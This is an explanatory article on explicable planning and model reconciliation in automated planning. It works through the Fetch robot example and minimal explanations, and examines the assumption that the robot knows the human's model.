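# Hand-specified human models and the known-model assumption in model reconciliation

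## What are the robot's model and the human's model?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A robot that plans this way uses a planning model, a formal description of its task and what each action requires and changes. People who watch the robot or work beside it have their own beliefs about the task and the robot's actions, and these beliefs are often incomplete or wrong. The robot's best plan can then look wasteful or even impossible to them.

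Explicable planning and model reconciliation are two lines of research on this mismatch. Both give the robot a second planning model of what the person believes about the robot and its task. In explicable planning, the robot uses the second model to choose a plan close to what the person expects. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own best plan and uses the second model to decide which of the person's beliefs to correct. Much of this research comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, and in much of it the researchers supply the second model themselves.

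### Planning models, plans and costs

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about the laboratory's work, build a planning model from five parts:

- a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at location 1". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false
- a set of actions. Each has preconditions (facts that must be true before the robot can act), add effects (facts that the action makes true) and delete effects (facts that it makes false)
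- an initial state
- a goal, which lists the facts that must be true at the end and leaves the rest open
- a cost for each action, which is a positive number.

The robot can carry out an action only in a state that contains all of the action's preconditions. Carrying it out removes its delete effects from the state and then inserts its add effects. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid in a model if the robot can carry out every action in order from the initial state and the final state satisfies the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less, so a model can have several optimal plans.

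All of these properties depend on the model. The same sequence of actions can be optimal in one model, suboptimal in a second and impossible in a third. C(π, M) denotes the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if π is not valid in M, and C_min(M) denotes the lowest cost of any plan in M. A plan π is optimal in M when C(π, M) = C_min(M).

Researchers usually write planning models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the paper that introduced model reconciliation, use it to describe Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Apart from the order of the facts, their definition of Fetch's "move" action runs as follows:

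```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (and (hand-tucked) (crouched) (robot-at ?from))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?from)) (robot-at ?to)))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for any two locations, so this one definition covers every journey the robot can make. The precondition line requires the arm to be tucked in, the torso to be low and the robot to be at the place it is leaving. The effect line has a delete effect, marked by "not", which removes the fact that the robot is at the old place, and an add effect, which adds the fact that it is at the new one.

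### Two models and two uses for the second

The robot's model, M_R, is the one it uses to plan. It need not describe the world accurately. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) point out in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a robot can only explain its decisions in terms of what it takes to be true.

The name "the human's model", M_H, is slightly misleading, because M_H is a planning model of the robot that the robot holds and attributes to the person. The 2024 book distinguishes three things the name could refer to: the model people use to plan their own actions, their actual beliefs about the robot, and the robot's approximation of those beliefs. M_H is the approximation. The 2021 article bluntly acknowledges the gap between this approximation and people's actual beliefs, noting that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head".

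M_H has the same five parts as M_R and can differ from it in any of them. The person may be wrong about where things are at the start, the goal, what an action needs or does, or its cost. In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues assume for convenience that every action in one model has a counterpart in the other. If the person does not know of an action, its counterpart in M_H is a dummy version whose preconditions can never be satisfied.

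Explicable planning was the first use of such a model. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, well-calculated moves. The manoeuvre may be optimal for a car with superior sensing and steering, but passengers who credit the car with no more than their own driving ability will think it reckless. To avoid this, the robot looks for a plan π that is valid in M_R and makes the following sum as small as possible:

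cost of π in M_R + distance between π and the plan that the person expects

The expected plans are the optimal plans in M_H, assuming that the person plans optimally too. Kulkarni and colleagues build their distance from three measures, which compare the actions in the two plans, the way one action's effects supply the preconditions of the next, and the states the robot passes through. The first and simplest measure divides the number of actions the plans share by the number of actions that occur in either, and subtracts the result from 1.

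According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the robot does not simply carry out the expected plan because that plan may be far too inefficient for it, or not feasible at all. The robot can use M_H to guide its choice of plan, but the plan has to work in M_R.

There may be no plan that both works for the robot and makes sense to the person, and model reconciliation is meant for that case. Chakraborti and colleagues define a model reconciliation problem as two models, M_R and M_H, and a plan that is optimal in M_R. They take both models as given. To solve the problem, the robot finds a set of corrections to M_H. In the 2017 paper, any set that brings the plan closer to optimal in the person's model counts as an explanation, and one that makes it fully optimal is a "complete" explanation. In the 2021 article, only a set that makes the plan fully optimal counts as an explanation. In both versions,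 each correction must agree with M_R. The 2017 paper notes that without this rule the robot could "explain" its plan with statements it knows to be false.

### The Fetch example

The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone steering it for the first time has no obvious way of knowing this. In the example, the robot and a block, b1, are at location 1, the robot's hand is empty, and the goal is to have the block at location 2. The person knows this starting state and goal but is mistaken about two of the robot's actions.

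| Action | Robot's model (M_R) | Human's model (M_H) |
|---|---|---|
| move | needs: robot at the starting place, arm tucked, torso lowered | needs: robot at the starting place |
| tuck | makes true: arm tucked, torso lowered | makes true: arm tucked |
| crouch | makes true: torso lowered | makes true: torso lowered |

The actions "tuck" and "crouch" have no preconditions in either model. Chakraborti and colleagues do not define the other two actions, "pick-up" and "put-down", in print. The example works as they describe if these two actions are the same in both models and do not affect the arm or torso facts, and if every action has a cost of 1.

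The robot's optimal plan then has four steps:

1. pick up b1
2. tuck
3. move from location 1 to location 2
4. put down b1.

The second step, tucking the arm, also lowers the torso, so the robot doesn't need a separate "crouch". In M_H nothing has to happen before a move, so the person expects three steps: pick up the block, move, put it down. The robot's plan is also valid in M_H, but it has four steps where the shortest plan has three, and the tuck looks unnecessary.

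Explicable planning cannot do much about this, because every valid plan in M_R contains a tuck. No other action produces the tucked arm that "move" requires. The robot's plan and the expected plan share three of four actions, so the action distance between them is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. No plan available to the robot gets closer, so the person will keep finding the tuck odd unless the robot explains it.

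The explanation from Chakraborti and colleagues makes a single correction to the person's model, adding a tucked arm as a precondition for moving from location 1 to location 2. Once the person accepts this, the three-step plan no longer works in their model. Some step has to tuck the arm, so the shortest plans have four steps, and the robot's plan is one of them. The person still does not know that the torso has to be low or that tucking the arm lowers it, but they don't need to know either fact for this plan.

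### Turning a model into a list of items

To say that one correction is enough, and that no smaller explanation exists, one has to be able to count corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues do this by rewriting each model as a set of single items. Every item states one thing:

- a fact is in the initial state, or in the goal
- an action has a certain fact as a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect
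- an action has a certain cost.

In their notation the correction above is "move-has-precondition-hand-tucked", with the two locations written into the name of the action. The model difference is then the set of items that appear in exactly one of the two lists. For Fetch it has three members:

- move needs a tucked arm
- move needs a lowered torso
- tuck lowers the torso.

All three are in M_R and missing from M_H, so each correction here adds an item to M_H. A correction would instead remove an item if M_H contained a precondition that M_R lacks.

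The size of the difference between the two models depends on how one counts. A cost is an item, so an action that costs 2 in one model and 5 in the other adds two items to the difference, the old value and the new one. The count also depends on whether one lists "move" once or once for each pair of locations. The printed correction for Fetch names a particular journey, but in their experiments Chakraborti and colleagues made and searched for differences in the general definitions, where "move" appears once. Counted that way, the Fetch difference has three items regardless of the number of locations.

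### From the full difference to a minimal explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues want an explanation to have four properties. It should be complete, meaning that the plan is optimal in the corrected model. It should be short. It should stay complete when the person learns more about M_R, which they call monotonicity. And the robot should be able to compute it fairly easily. These properties conflict, and the types of explanation in the 2017 paper are different compromises among them.

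The simplest explanation is a model patch explanation, which tells the person every difference between the two models. For Fetch, that means all three items. It turns M_H into M_R, so it is always complete, and nothing the person learns later can invalidate it. It also requires no search. However, it can be long, because two realistic models may differ in many ways that are irrelevant to the plan.

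A plan patch explanation is meant to be shorter because it covers only the actions in the plan. For Fetch it is no shorter, because all three items concern "move" and "tuck", which are both in the plan. A plan patch can also fail to explain why the robot chose its plan. Suppose the person also believed that the robot could throw the block to location 2 in one step. "Throw" is not in the robot's plan, so a plan patch would not correct that belief, and the person would still think a shorter plan existed.

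A minimally complete explanation (MCE) is the smallest set of corrections after which the robot's plan is optimal in the person's model. With three items, there are eight possible sets of corrections, including the empty one, which is few enough to check them all.

| Corrections to M_H | Cheapest plan in the corrected model | The robot's four-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 steps | valid, but one step too long |
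| move needs a tucked arm | 4 steps | optimal |
| move needs a lowered torso | 4 steps, with "crouch" | not valid |
| tuck lowers the torso | 3 steps | valid, but one step too long |
| move needs a tucked arm; move needs a lowered torso | 5 steps, with "tuck" and "crouch" | not valid |
| move needs a tucked arm; tuck lowers the torso | 4 steps | optimal |
| move needs a lowered torso; tuck lowers the torso | 4 steps | optimal, level with a plan that uses "crouch" |
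| all three | 4 steps | optimal |

The second row is the MCE, the only single correction that works. If the person hears only that moving needs a lowered torso, they will think the robot's plan cannot be carried out, since in their model tucking does not lower the torso.

The table also shows a weakness of MCEs. Suppose the person accepts the MCE and later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. This is true in M_R, so learning it brings their model closer to the robot's. But their model is now the one in the fifth row, where the robot has to tuck and crouch before it moves, so the plan that made sense after the MCE looks impossible.

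A minimally monotonic explanation (MME) guards against this. It is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whichever remaining differences the person later learns about. For Fetch, Chakraborti and colleagues give two corrections: tuck lowers the torso, and move needs a lowered torso. (As printed, the second correction is for the move from location 2 to location 1, apparently by mistake, since the plan goes the other way.) The only remaining difference is that moving needs a tucked arm, and adding it leads to the last row, where the plan is still optimal.

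This pair does not contain the MCE. Sreedharan and colleagues use the Fetch example in the 2021 article to show that an MCE need not be part of an MME, although an MCE is never longer than an MME. They also note that there can be more than one MCE or MME. Fetch has a second MME, made up of "move needs a tucked arm" and "tuck lowers the torso", which does contain the MCE.

The two MMEs leave the person with different beliefs. After the printed pair, the person thinks that a move requires only a lowered torso, and that crouching would have worked as well as tucking. The robot's plan is optimal in their model because it ties with the crouching plan. But in M_R the robot cannot move with its arm out, so a person who acted on that belief would repeat the mistake that the example began with. Completeness, as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, concerns one plan for one task and does not require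 the person to have the right reason for each step.

In the Fetch example, the person thinks the robot's plan is too long. The 2021 article adds an example in which the person thinks the plan is impossible. A robot is scouting a damaged building for a commander outside, and both started with the same blueprint. Since then, some passages have opened and rubble has closed others, but only the robot has seen these changes. Its best route runs through a passage that the commander believes is blocked, while the route the commander expects is now closed. The two models differ in the initial state, and the MCE is again a single item, that the passage is open. The robot need not mention the rubble on the other route, because its own route is optimal in the commander's corrected model even with that error left in. Showing that a plan can be carried out is not always enough, because another false belief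 may still make a different plan look better to the person. The explanation must then address that belief too.

### Searching for a minimally complete explanation

For three differences one can draw up a table. For larger numbers Chakraborti and colleagues use A* search, a standard method that keeps a queue of candidates and always takes the most promising one next. The candidates in this case are whole planning models. The procedure is:

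1. Put M_H in the queue with an empty set of corrections.
2. Take out the model with the fewest corrections and compute the cost of its cheapest plan.
3. If the robot's plan is valid in that model and costs no more than this, stop. The corrections made so far are the MCE.
4. Otherwise, make new models from this one, each with one further correction towards M_R. A correction either adds an item that M_R has or removes one that M_R lacks. Put the new models in the queue, leave out any that the search has already dealt with, and return to step 2.

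All corrections count equally, and the search checks every model with one correction before any model with two, so the first success uses the fewest corrections possible. A designer who thinks some corrections are harder for people to take in can give those a higher weight without changing the procedure.

For Fetch, the search begins with M_H, where the optimal plan has three steps, while the robot's plan has four. M_H fails the test, so the search adds three models to the queue, each correcting one item in the difference. If it first tests the model with the correction "move needs a tucked arm", it ends there. If it first tests one of the others, that model fails and the search queues models with two corrections, but it tests all three single corrections before any of these. The search therefore tests at most four models.

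When several models have the same number of corrections, the procedure first tries those whose latest correction concerns an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would currently expect. A correction to any other action cannot by itself change which of the two plans has the lower cost. The rule makes no difference for Fetch, where all the corrections concern "move" or "tuck".

The search for an MME runs in the opposite direction. It starts at M_R and removes corrections to find the largest set that the robot can omit without any risk to the plan. In the Fetch example, the robot can omit either of the two preconditions of "move" but not both, and it can never omit the effect of "tuck". Each of the two MMEs above therefore contains the effect of "tuck" and one precondition of "move".

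Both searches can take a lot of computation. A difference of k items allows 2^k sets of corrections, so ten items give 1,024 models, and the robot has to solve a planning problem optimally to test each one. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* that a yes-or-no version of the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which lies one level above NP. The two levels match the two parts of the task, which are finding a set of corrections and ruling out every better plan in the corrected model. According to Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, most methods still rely on blind breadth-first search, which tries the models in order of size with little to guide it. One of their two alternatives assigns the two parts to different agents,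 a leader that picks the explanation and a follower that checks it.

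## What is assumed when the human's model is called known?

The search for an explanation starts from two complete planning models. The robot already has M_R, because it plans with it, but it must get M_H from somewhere else. In the introduction to their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues admit that the human's model "is not directly made available to the robot", that the robot would have to learn it, and that a learned model might differ from the robot's own in form and level of abstraction. They still assume that the robot has the human's model, in PDDL like its own, so that they can concentrate on generating explanations.

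This premise is the known-model assumption. It has several parts, and a method can drop one of them while still relying on the rest.

| Part of the assumption | What it means in the Fetch example |
|---|---|
| Access | The robot can look up what the person believes about "move", "tuck" and "crouch". |
| Certainty | The robot holds one version of these beliefs and allows for no other. |
| Language | The beliefs take the form of preconditions and effects in PDDL. |
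| Vocabulary | Both models use the name "hand-tucked" for a tucked arm and "crouched" for a lowered torso. |
| Level of detail | The person thinks about the task in steps of the same size as the robot's, such as tucking and moving. |
| Stability | The person's beliefs change only when the robot corrects them. |
| Standard | Wherever the two models differ, M_R is right. |

Even if all of this holds, the robot knows only what the person believes. To predict which plan they expect, it also needs an account of how they reason from those beliefs.

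### Access and certainty

The Fetch example does not describe any particular person. In a footnote to it, Sreedharan and colleagues mention the generic user models that software designers use, which represent an average user and omit details that only experts know. Someone who steers the robot may know more than this average user, or less.

Suppose this person has read that the torso must be low before the robot drives, but does not know that tucking the arm lowers it. The designer wrote M_H for a complete newcomer, so it lacks the torso precondition. The robot therefore gives the one-item explanation from the previous section, that moving needs a tucked arm. Given what they have read, the person then thinks the robot has to crouch as well as tuck, so its plan still looks impossible to them. They needed to hear that tucking the arm lowers the torso. That explanation is also one item long,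 but the robot did not choose it because it would not have helped in M_H.

A minimally monotonic explanation would have worked for this person, because it still holds if they already knew some of the remaining differences. However, this protection covers only true beliefs missing from M_H. None of the explanations in the 2017 paper is sure to correct a false belief that the person holds but M_H omits. Even a model patch can fail, because it covers only the differences between M_R and M_H.

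The 2017 definition makes M_H the human's own approximation of the robot's planning problem, so M_H cannot be wrong about the human. The 2021 article allows for such errors by making it the robot's approximation instead. Sreedharan and colleagues name precise knowledge of M_H as the main assumption of their basic framework. They defend the assumption as a first step but concede that such knowledge is "hard to achieve in practice". They add that a robot that learns about a person by interacting with them may end up with a set of possible models instead of one.

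### Language and vocabulary

PDDL makes every belief definite. In M_H, moving either requires a tucked arm or does not. A person might think the robot usually tucks its arm, or might never have considered the question, but M_H has no separate way to record either state of mind.

The remark by Sreedharan and colleagues that there is no PDDL inside anyone's head partly answers this. M_H is meant to capture the information in the person's beliefs, whatever form those beliefs take. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) adds that model reconciliation does not depend on PDDL, since the person's model could equally be a graph or a logic program. This answers a complaint about PDDL in particular, but the two models still have to be in the same language, because the robot finds their differences by comparing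 them item by item.

The comparison also relies on both models using the same names. If moving required "arm-folded" in M_H and "hand-tucked" in M_R, and both names meant the same condition, the robot would count two differences where there are none. People do not keep to a robot's names in ordinary conversation. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, describe a robot arm on a wheelchair whose user asks about a "greenish cup" when the robot's name for the object is "green_mug". They use a large language model to match the two names.

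A missing name causes more trouble than a mismatched one. Chakraborti and colleagues fix the list of possible items before the search begins, using only the facts and actions that occur in M_R or M_H. If a belief involves a fact that is in neither model, no item on the list expresses it, so the search cannot find the belief and the test for a complete explanation cannot detect that anything is missing.

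For example, suppose the person thinks Fetch's battery is flat and the robot has to recharge before it can drive. Neither Fetch model includes a fact about the battery, so the robot computes the same explanation as before, and its plan passes the optimality test in the corrected M_H. The person now accepts that the arm has to be tucked but still thinks the robot will not reach location 2.

A designer who foresaw this could add the battery to M_H, since the 2021 article allows the two models to use different facts. But that helps only with beliefs the designer has thought of. A robot can also learn about a missing word from the person. In the system that Besch and colleagues built, a user may ask why the arm cannot grasp a pineapple. The robot discovers only through this question that its database of objects has no pineapple, and it can explain that it does not know what a pineapple is.

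### The same level of detail

A planning model divides a task into steps of a certain size. Fetch's "tuck" is a single step, although it involves many movements of the arm's joints. A person may think in larger steps, such as "bring the block". Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their article assumes the robot and the person understand the task at the same granularity. They warn that ignoring differences in expertise can confuse people and give them too much information, and point out that doctors explain things differently to colleagues than to patients. In the basic search, though, every item that the robot adds to M_H comes from M_R in the robot's own terms, so the person gets the robot's level of detail whether or not it suits them.

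Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023) show how badly this can fit in *PLEASE*, a paper on personalised explanations. They use a version of model reconciliation in which both models are sets of logical formulas. In one example, the robot has to explain why a truck cannot drive from location 1 to location 2 and to location 3 at the same time. The reason is a rule that only one action can happen at a time, and in logical form this rule names every pair of actions in the problem. A person who does not know the rule has to be told all of it, even though a version naming only the two journeys would be enough. Vasileiou and Yeoh note that methods that do not use logic do not necessarily have this problem.

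Vasileiou and Yeoh also tested what happens when an explanation contains words that people do not know. They recruited 120 people online, who directed an imaginary robot around a grid. The robot sent some data to their station without being asked and then explained why. Vasileiou and Yeoh replaced some terms in the explanation with Greek letters and told participants what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half of the participants received an explanation that used only the terms they knew, and the other half received the standard one. Everyone rated the explanation they received on a five-point scale.

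| Letters with known meanings | "Helped me understand": known terms only | "Helped me understand": standard | "Confident in my understanding": known terms only | "Confident in my understanding": standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3.90 | 2.65 | 4.15 | 2.30 |
| two | 4.45 | 2.60 | 4.30 | 2.65 |
| three | 3.60 | 2.70 | 3.45 | 2.75 |

With one or two known letters, the personalised explanation scored significantly higher on all seven questions Vasileiou and Yeoh asked. With three known letters, it did so on only three questions, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant. The study measured how people felt about the explanations, not whether they understood them. Random Greek letters are also an extreme case of unfamiliar vocabulary, because a real user could often guess something from an ordinary word. Still, the study is evidence that a formally correct explanation can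 leave people dissatisfied because it uses terms they don't know.

### Beliefs that change only through corrections

In the search, only the robot's corrections change M_H, and every correction takes effect. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person may negotiate instead of accepting an explanation. But their test for completeness uses the corrected M_H, which matches the person's beliefs only if the person accepts every correction.

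People also learn about a robot by watching it act. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, object that earlier explicable planning methods keep the person's model fixed throughout the task. They grant that this may be harmless when the robot presents its whole plan at once, but argue that it fails when a person works alongside the robot and sees one action after another. For example, someone who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again when that would be useful, even if they did not know beforehand that it could.

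Their main example is a robot that has to collect four valuables, A, B, C and D, from a burning building. Its supervisor knows the layout and where the fire is, and expects the robot to take the shortest route, which collects the valuables in the order D, C, A, B. The robot is sensitive to heat and prefers to avoid long corridors near the fire, so its optimal plan is C, D, A, B. If the supervisor's model never changed, the robot's most explicable plan would be the shortest route, despite the heat.

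But a supervisor who sees the robot go for C first will probably guess that it is avoiding the fire and expect it to keep doing so. The lowest-cost plan could then confuse them, because it uses a short passage beside the fire on the way to A. Hanni and Zhang prefer a third plan, C, D, B, A, which goes round that passage. Its cost is slightly higher, but each step makes sense to someone who has seen the earlier ones. A robot that held M_H fixed would have no reason to pick this plan.

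Hanni and Zhang assume neither stability nor certainty, since their robot tracks how likely each of several models is as the person watches. They still assume that the robot knows the full set of models the person might have, that M_R is one of them, and that both sides agree on the initial state and the goal. The supervisor in the example can change their mind about the heat only because the designer included heat among the things the supervisor might be wrong about.

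Sreedharan and colleagues noticed a related case, in which a robot explains a plan it has already carried out. The robot can leave out any correction whose only purpose is to show that the plan was possible. For example, a person who thought a corridor was blocked, and then saw the robot come through it, can work out that it was clear. The article treats such explanations as outside its scope. M_H can also go out of date unnoticed over longer periods. The 2020 survey lists models that drift over long interactions among the reasons a person and a machine come to disagree.

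### The robot's model as the standard

Requiring every correction to agree with M_R prevents the robot from lying, but it also makes the robot treat anything missing from M_R as the person's mistake.

Suppose the designer has now added the battery to M_H, so that in M_H the battery is flat, moving needs a charged battery, and the robot can recharge. M_R still has no fact about the battery. The robot's plan doesn't include recharging, so it is not valid in M_H. The robot cannot tell the person that the battery is charged, because M_R does not contain that fact. It can only make the plan valid by removing the precondition, which means telling the person that moving does not need a charged battery. The rules of the search allow this correction. If the battery really is flat, the person was right that the plan would fail, and the robot has convinced them otherwise.

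The basic framework founded by Sreedharan and colleagues leaves out cases in which the robot is wrong about the world and has to update its own model, for instance when it is helping a person make a decision. They do not claim that the robot is always right, and they say that a fuller dialogue would include these cases.

Besch and colleagues focus on errors in the robot's own model, M_R. Robots that rely on cameras and other sensors often get the current scene wrong. For example, their robot may refuse to open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open. Model reconciliation usually treats M_R as correct, so the robot could explain this belief, but the drawer would stay closed. Besch and colleagues let the user answer that the drawer is closed, and the robot then changes M_R to match. The user can correct only what the robot believes about the current scene. Teaching it a new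 kind of object or skill often takes an expert, so M_R largely remains the standard for general knowledge.

### Reasons for making the assumption

The assumption that the human's model, M_H, is known replaced a stronger one, that M_H is identical to the planner's model, M_R. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, much of the earlier research on explaining plans had the planner justify its decisions in terms of its own model, as though the listener shared it. This may suit an expert who is debugging the system and knows it intimately, but it does not suit most users. Assuming a known M_H that can differ from M_R in any of its parts is more general.

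Assuming that M_H is known also separates the problem of estimating the person's beliefs from the problem of computing an explanation. If a robot had to do both, a poor explanation could result from either step. When M_H is given, an explanation is either complete or not, and researchers can prove that a search returns the shortest complete explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues later adapt the same search to handle uncertainty about M_H.

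The assumption is quite realistic in some situations, and the search-and-rescue example is the best of them. The robot can use the blueprint it shares with the commander as M_H, so nobody has to guess what the commander thinks. The model difference is then the robot's own record of what has changed since the blueprint. The blueprint also helps with language, vocabulary and level of detail, because both sides can describe the building in terms of the same passages.

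This works as long as the blueprint is the commander's only source of information. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that other people or robots may be working inside the building too, and any of them could have told the commander about a collapsed wall. A blueprint also contains nothing about the robot. In a later version of the example, the commander does not realise that the robot cannot use its hands. The robot, for its part, is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs:

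- whether one passage is open
- whether another passage is open
- whether the robot can use its hands
- whether it needs its arm to clear rubble.

The commander may or may not hold each of the four beliefs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 models the commander might have. Only the two beliefs about passages could be checked against a blueprint.

In other settings it is harder to say what would take the blueprint's place. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues also lists tutoring systems, where student and instructor have different models, and smart rooms with sensors in many places. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that people in a smart room find it especially hard to know what the system sees and hears. There would be just as much reason to doubt the system's model of what those people believe about it.

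### Objections about practical use

Vasileiou and Yeoh accept that the assumption was necessary to establish the foundations of model reconciliation. But they object that it limits the methods' practical use, because a designer who is unsure about the person has no good way to write M_H. The designer could include only what they are confident about, but Vasileiou and Yeoh expect that this will usually be very little. M_H will then be almost empty, and the robot will give long explanations full of things the person already knows. Filling in the rest with guesses avoids this excess, but if the guesses are wrong, the explanation may make no sense to the person. The Fetch user who had read about the torso was in a similar position, although there the designer had underestimated what the user knew.

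They propose a compromise in which the robot has a list of the task-related words the person knows and whatever part of M_H the designer is sure of. A person can know a word without knowing how it relates to the task, so the list requires less of the designer than a full model would, but the robot still has to be given it.

The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues offers a possible reply to the worry about wrong guesses. It points out that the content of an explanation comes from the robot's model, M_R, and that the person's model, M_H, only helps to filter out what would not be new or relevant to them. On this view, a wrong M_H cannot make the robot say anything that contradicts M_R. At worst, the robot picks the wrong things to say. The explanation would still be honest, but it may be less useful, since the purpose of a minimal explanation is to pick the right things to say. Chakraborti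 and colleagues take the point as a reason to look for methods that do without an explicit M_H.

Besch and colleagues, whose robot helps people with severe motor impairments with everyday tasks at home, consider it unrealistic to assume that the robot knows the user's mental model, because it would be cumbersome for the user to state all of it. Stating only the beliefs that differ from the robot's would not be easy either, because, as they observe, people sometimes do not know that an object or an action is unknown to the robot.

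This objection is strongest if the user has to supply the model. In the 2017 paper, the robot is expected to learn the model instead. The user would then not have to write it down, but the robot would have only an estimate. Sreedharan and colleagues treat learning the model as a separate problem, and in 2021 they called it an active area of research that they had left "mostly untouched".

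## Does knowing the human's model tell the robot what the person expects?

Even with a complete and accurate M_H, a robot would still have to work out which plan the person expects. Researchers usually assume the person expects a plan that is optimal in M_H.

In a footnote to their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the person can plan as well as the robot's planner, and so can compute the optimal plan for any problem. According to the 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues, most research on making robot behaviour understandable likewise treats people as perfectly rational.

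### Same beliefs, different expectations

M_H contains nothing about how well the person plans, or which plan they would pick if several were equally good.

Ties occur even in the Fetch example. Suppose two people have learned that the robot must tuck its arm before moving. One expects it to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, while the other expects it to tuck before picking up the block. Both plans have four steps and are optimal in the corrected M_H, so the robot cannot tell from the model which person it is dealing with.

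When several plans are optimal in M_H, Kulkarni and colleagues count all of them as expected plans and compare the robot's plan with the closest one. The calculated distance may therefore understate how odd the robot's behaviour seems to a person who had a different optimal plan in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in the book that the robot cannot know which plan the person is comparing its behaviour with, and they call the closest one a stand-in.

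People also differ in how well they search for plans. Almost anyone could find the best plan for Fetch, but larger tasks are harder. The book describes RADAR, a decision-support system that could help coordinate fire engines and rescuers. Its intended users are experts whose knowledge of the task is about as detailed as the system's model, but they may be too overloaded to construct a plan. For such a user, M_H and M_R could be identical. There would then be nothing for model reconciliation to correct, yet the user might not see why the proposed plan is a good one. For these cases, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest other kinds of help, such as simplifying the problem or letting the user name an alternative plan and showing how it compares.

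Someone who cannot find the best plan may still trust the robot to find it. They expect the robot to do well but have no particular sequence of actions in mind, so there is no expected plan from which to measure the robot's plan's distance.

The assumption causes fewer problems for explanations than for explicable planning. A complete explanation makes the robot's plan optimal in the corrected M_H, so no alternative the person has thought of can have a lower cost, as long as they work out its steps and cost correctly. The explanation therefore also works for someone who had only thought of a mediocre plan, although it may correct beliefs that would never have led them to a better one. In explicable planning, however, a robot that is wrong about the expected plan may accept extra cost to imitate a plan that nobody had in mind.

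### Looser versions of the assumption

In the same footnote, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the assumption. One is to accept any plan whose cost is within a margin δ of the optimum. The test for a complete explanation then becomes

|C(π, M) − C_min(M)| < δ

where M is the corrected M_H. In the original M_H for Fetch, the robot's plan costs 4 and the cheapest plan costs 3. If δ is 0.5, the robot has to explain the tuck. If δ is 1.5, its plan already passes and it has nothing to explain. The right value depends on the person, and M_H does not supply it.

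The other suggestion is to consider the K best plans instead of only the best one. For Fetch, the best plan in M_H has three steps. Adding one "tuck" or "crouch" at any of four points in it gives eight more valid plans with four steps each, including the robot's own plan. If K is 2, the list contains the three-step plan and an arbitrary four-step plan, because all eight rank equally. The robot's plan is sure to be on the list only if K is at least 9.

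The two user studies in the 2021 article test neither relaxation. Researchers in robotics have worked with other models of imperfect planning, and Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, reviews several from her own research. One of them treats people as approximately rational. They are more likely to choose a course of action the higher its total reward, but they do not always choose the best:

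probability of a plan ∝ exp(reward of the plan)

In the Fetch example, if the reward is minus the number of steps and only the nine plans above are considered, the three-step plan has a probability of about 25% and each four-step plan about 9%. The optimal plan is still the most likely, but there is about a 75% chance that the person expects a different one. If each step counted five times as much, the probability of the three-step plan would rise to about 95%. The model therefore needs a scale for the reward as well as a formula, and someone has to estimate that scale from how people behave.

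In another of these models, people are short-sighted planners. Someone who knows that a mug has to go on a shelf may still take it from a robot with the grip that is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it there. A robot that allows for this can offer the mug at an angle that makes the comfortable grip a good one for the shelf too.

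Dragan also reports an experiment in which the robot did assume perfect planning. 234 people recruited online worked with a simulated robot on travelling salesman problems, which involve visiting a set of places efficiently. The robot computed the best joint plan and assumed that its partner would follow it. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the plan as its partner moved than when it kept to the original. The robot's initial prediction did not have to be right, because the robot could see what its partner did and adjust.

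Expectations are harder for a robot to predict because it cannot see them. It finds out that it was wrong only if the person asks a question or objects. The mug and travelling salesman experiments also concern what people do themselves, not what they expect a robot to do. Someone who takes shortcuts in their own planning may not expect a robot to take the same ones.

### Measuring the distance between two plans

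Kulkarni and colleagues keep the assumption of optimal planning. They start with M_R and M_H, and assume that the two models contain the same facts and that the person knows the initial state and the goal. The models can therefore differ only in the robot's actions and their costs. A planner computes the optimal plans in M_H, and three formulas measure how far the robot's plan is from each of them. Each distance ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1.

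For Fetch, the action distance was 0.25, because the two plans share three actions out of four.

The causal link distance applies the same formula to the links between actions. As Kulkarni and colleagues define it, a link exists when an action makes a fact true that the next action needs. In the robot's plan, "tuck" provides two facts for "move" (arm tucked and torso lowered), and "move" provides one for "put down" (robot at location 2). The expected plan has only the last of these links. The plans share one link out of three, so the distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

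The state sequence distance compares, step by step, the states the robot passes through in two plans. For each pair of states, it divides the number of facts they share by the number that occur in either, and subtracts the result from 1. If one plan is longer, each extra step counts as a complete mismatch. The distance is the sum of these values divided by the length of the longer plan.

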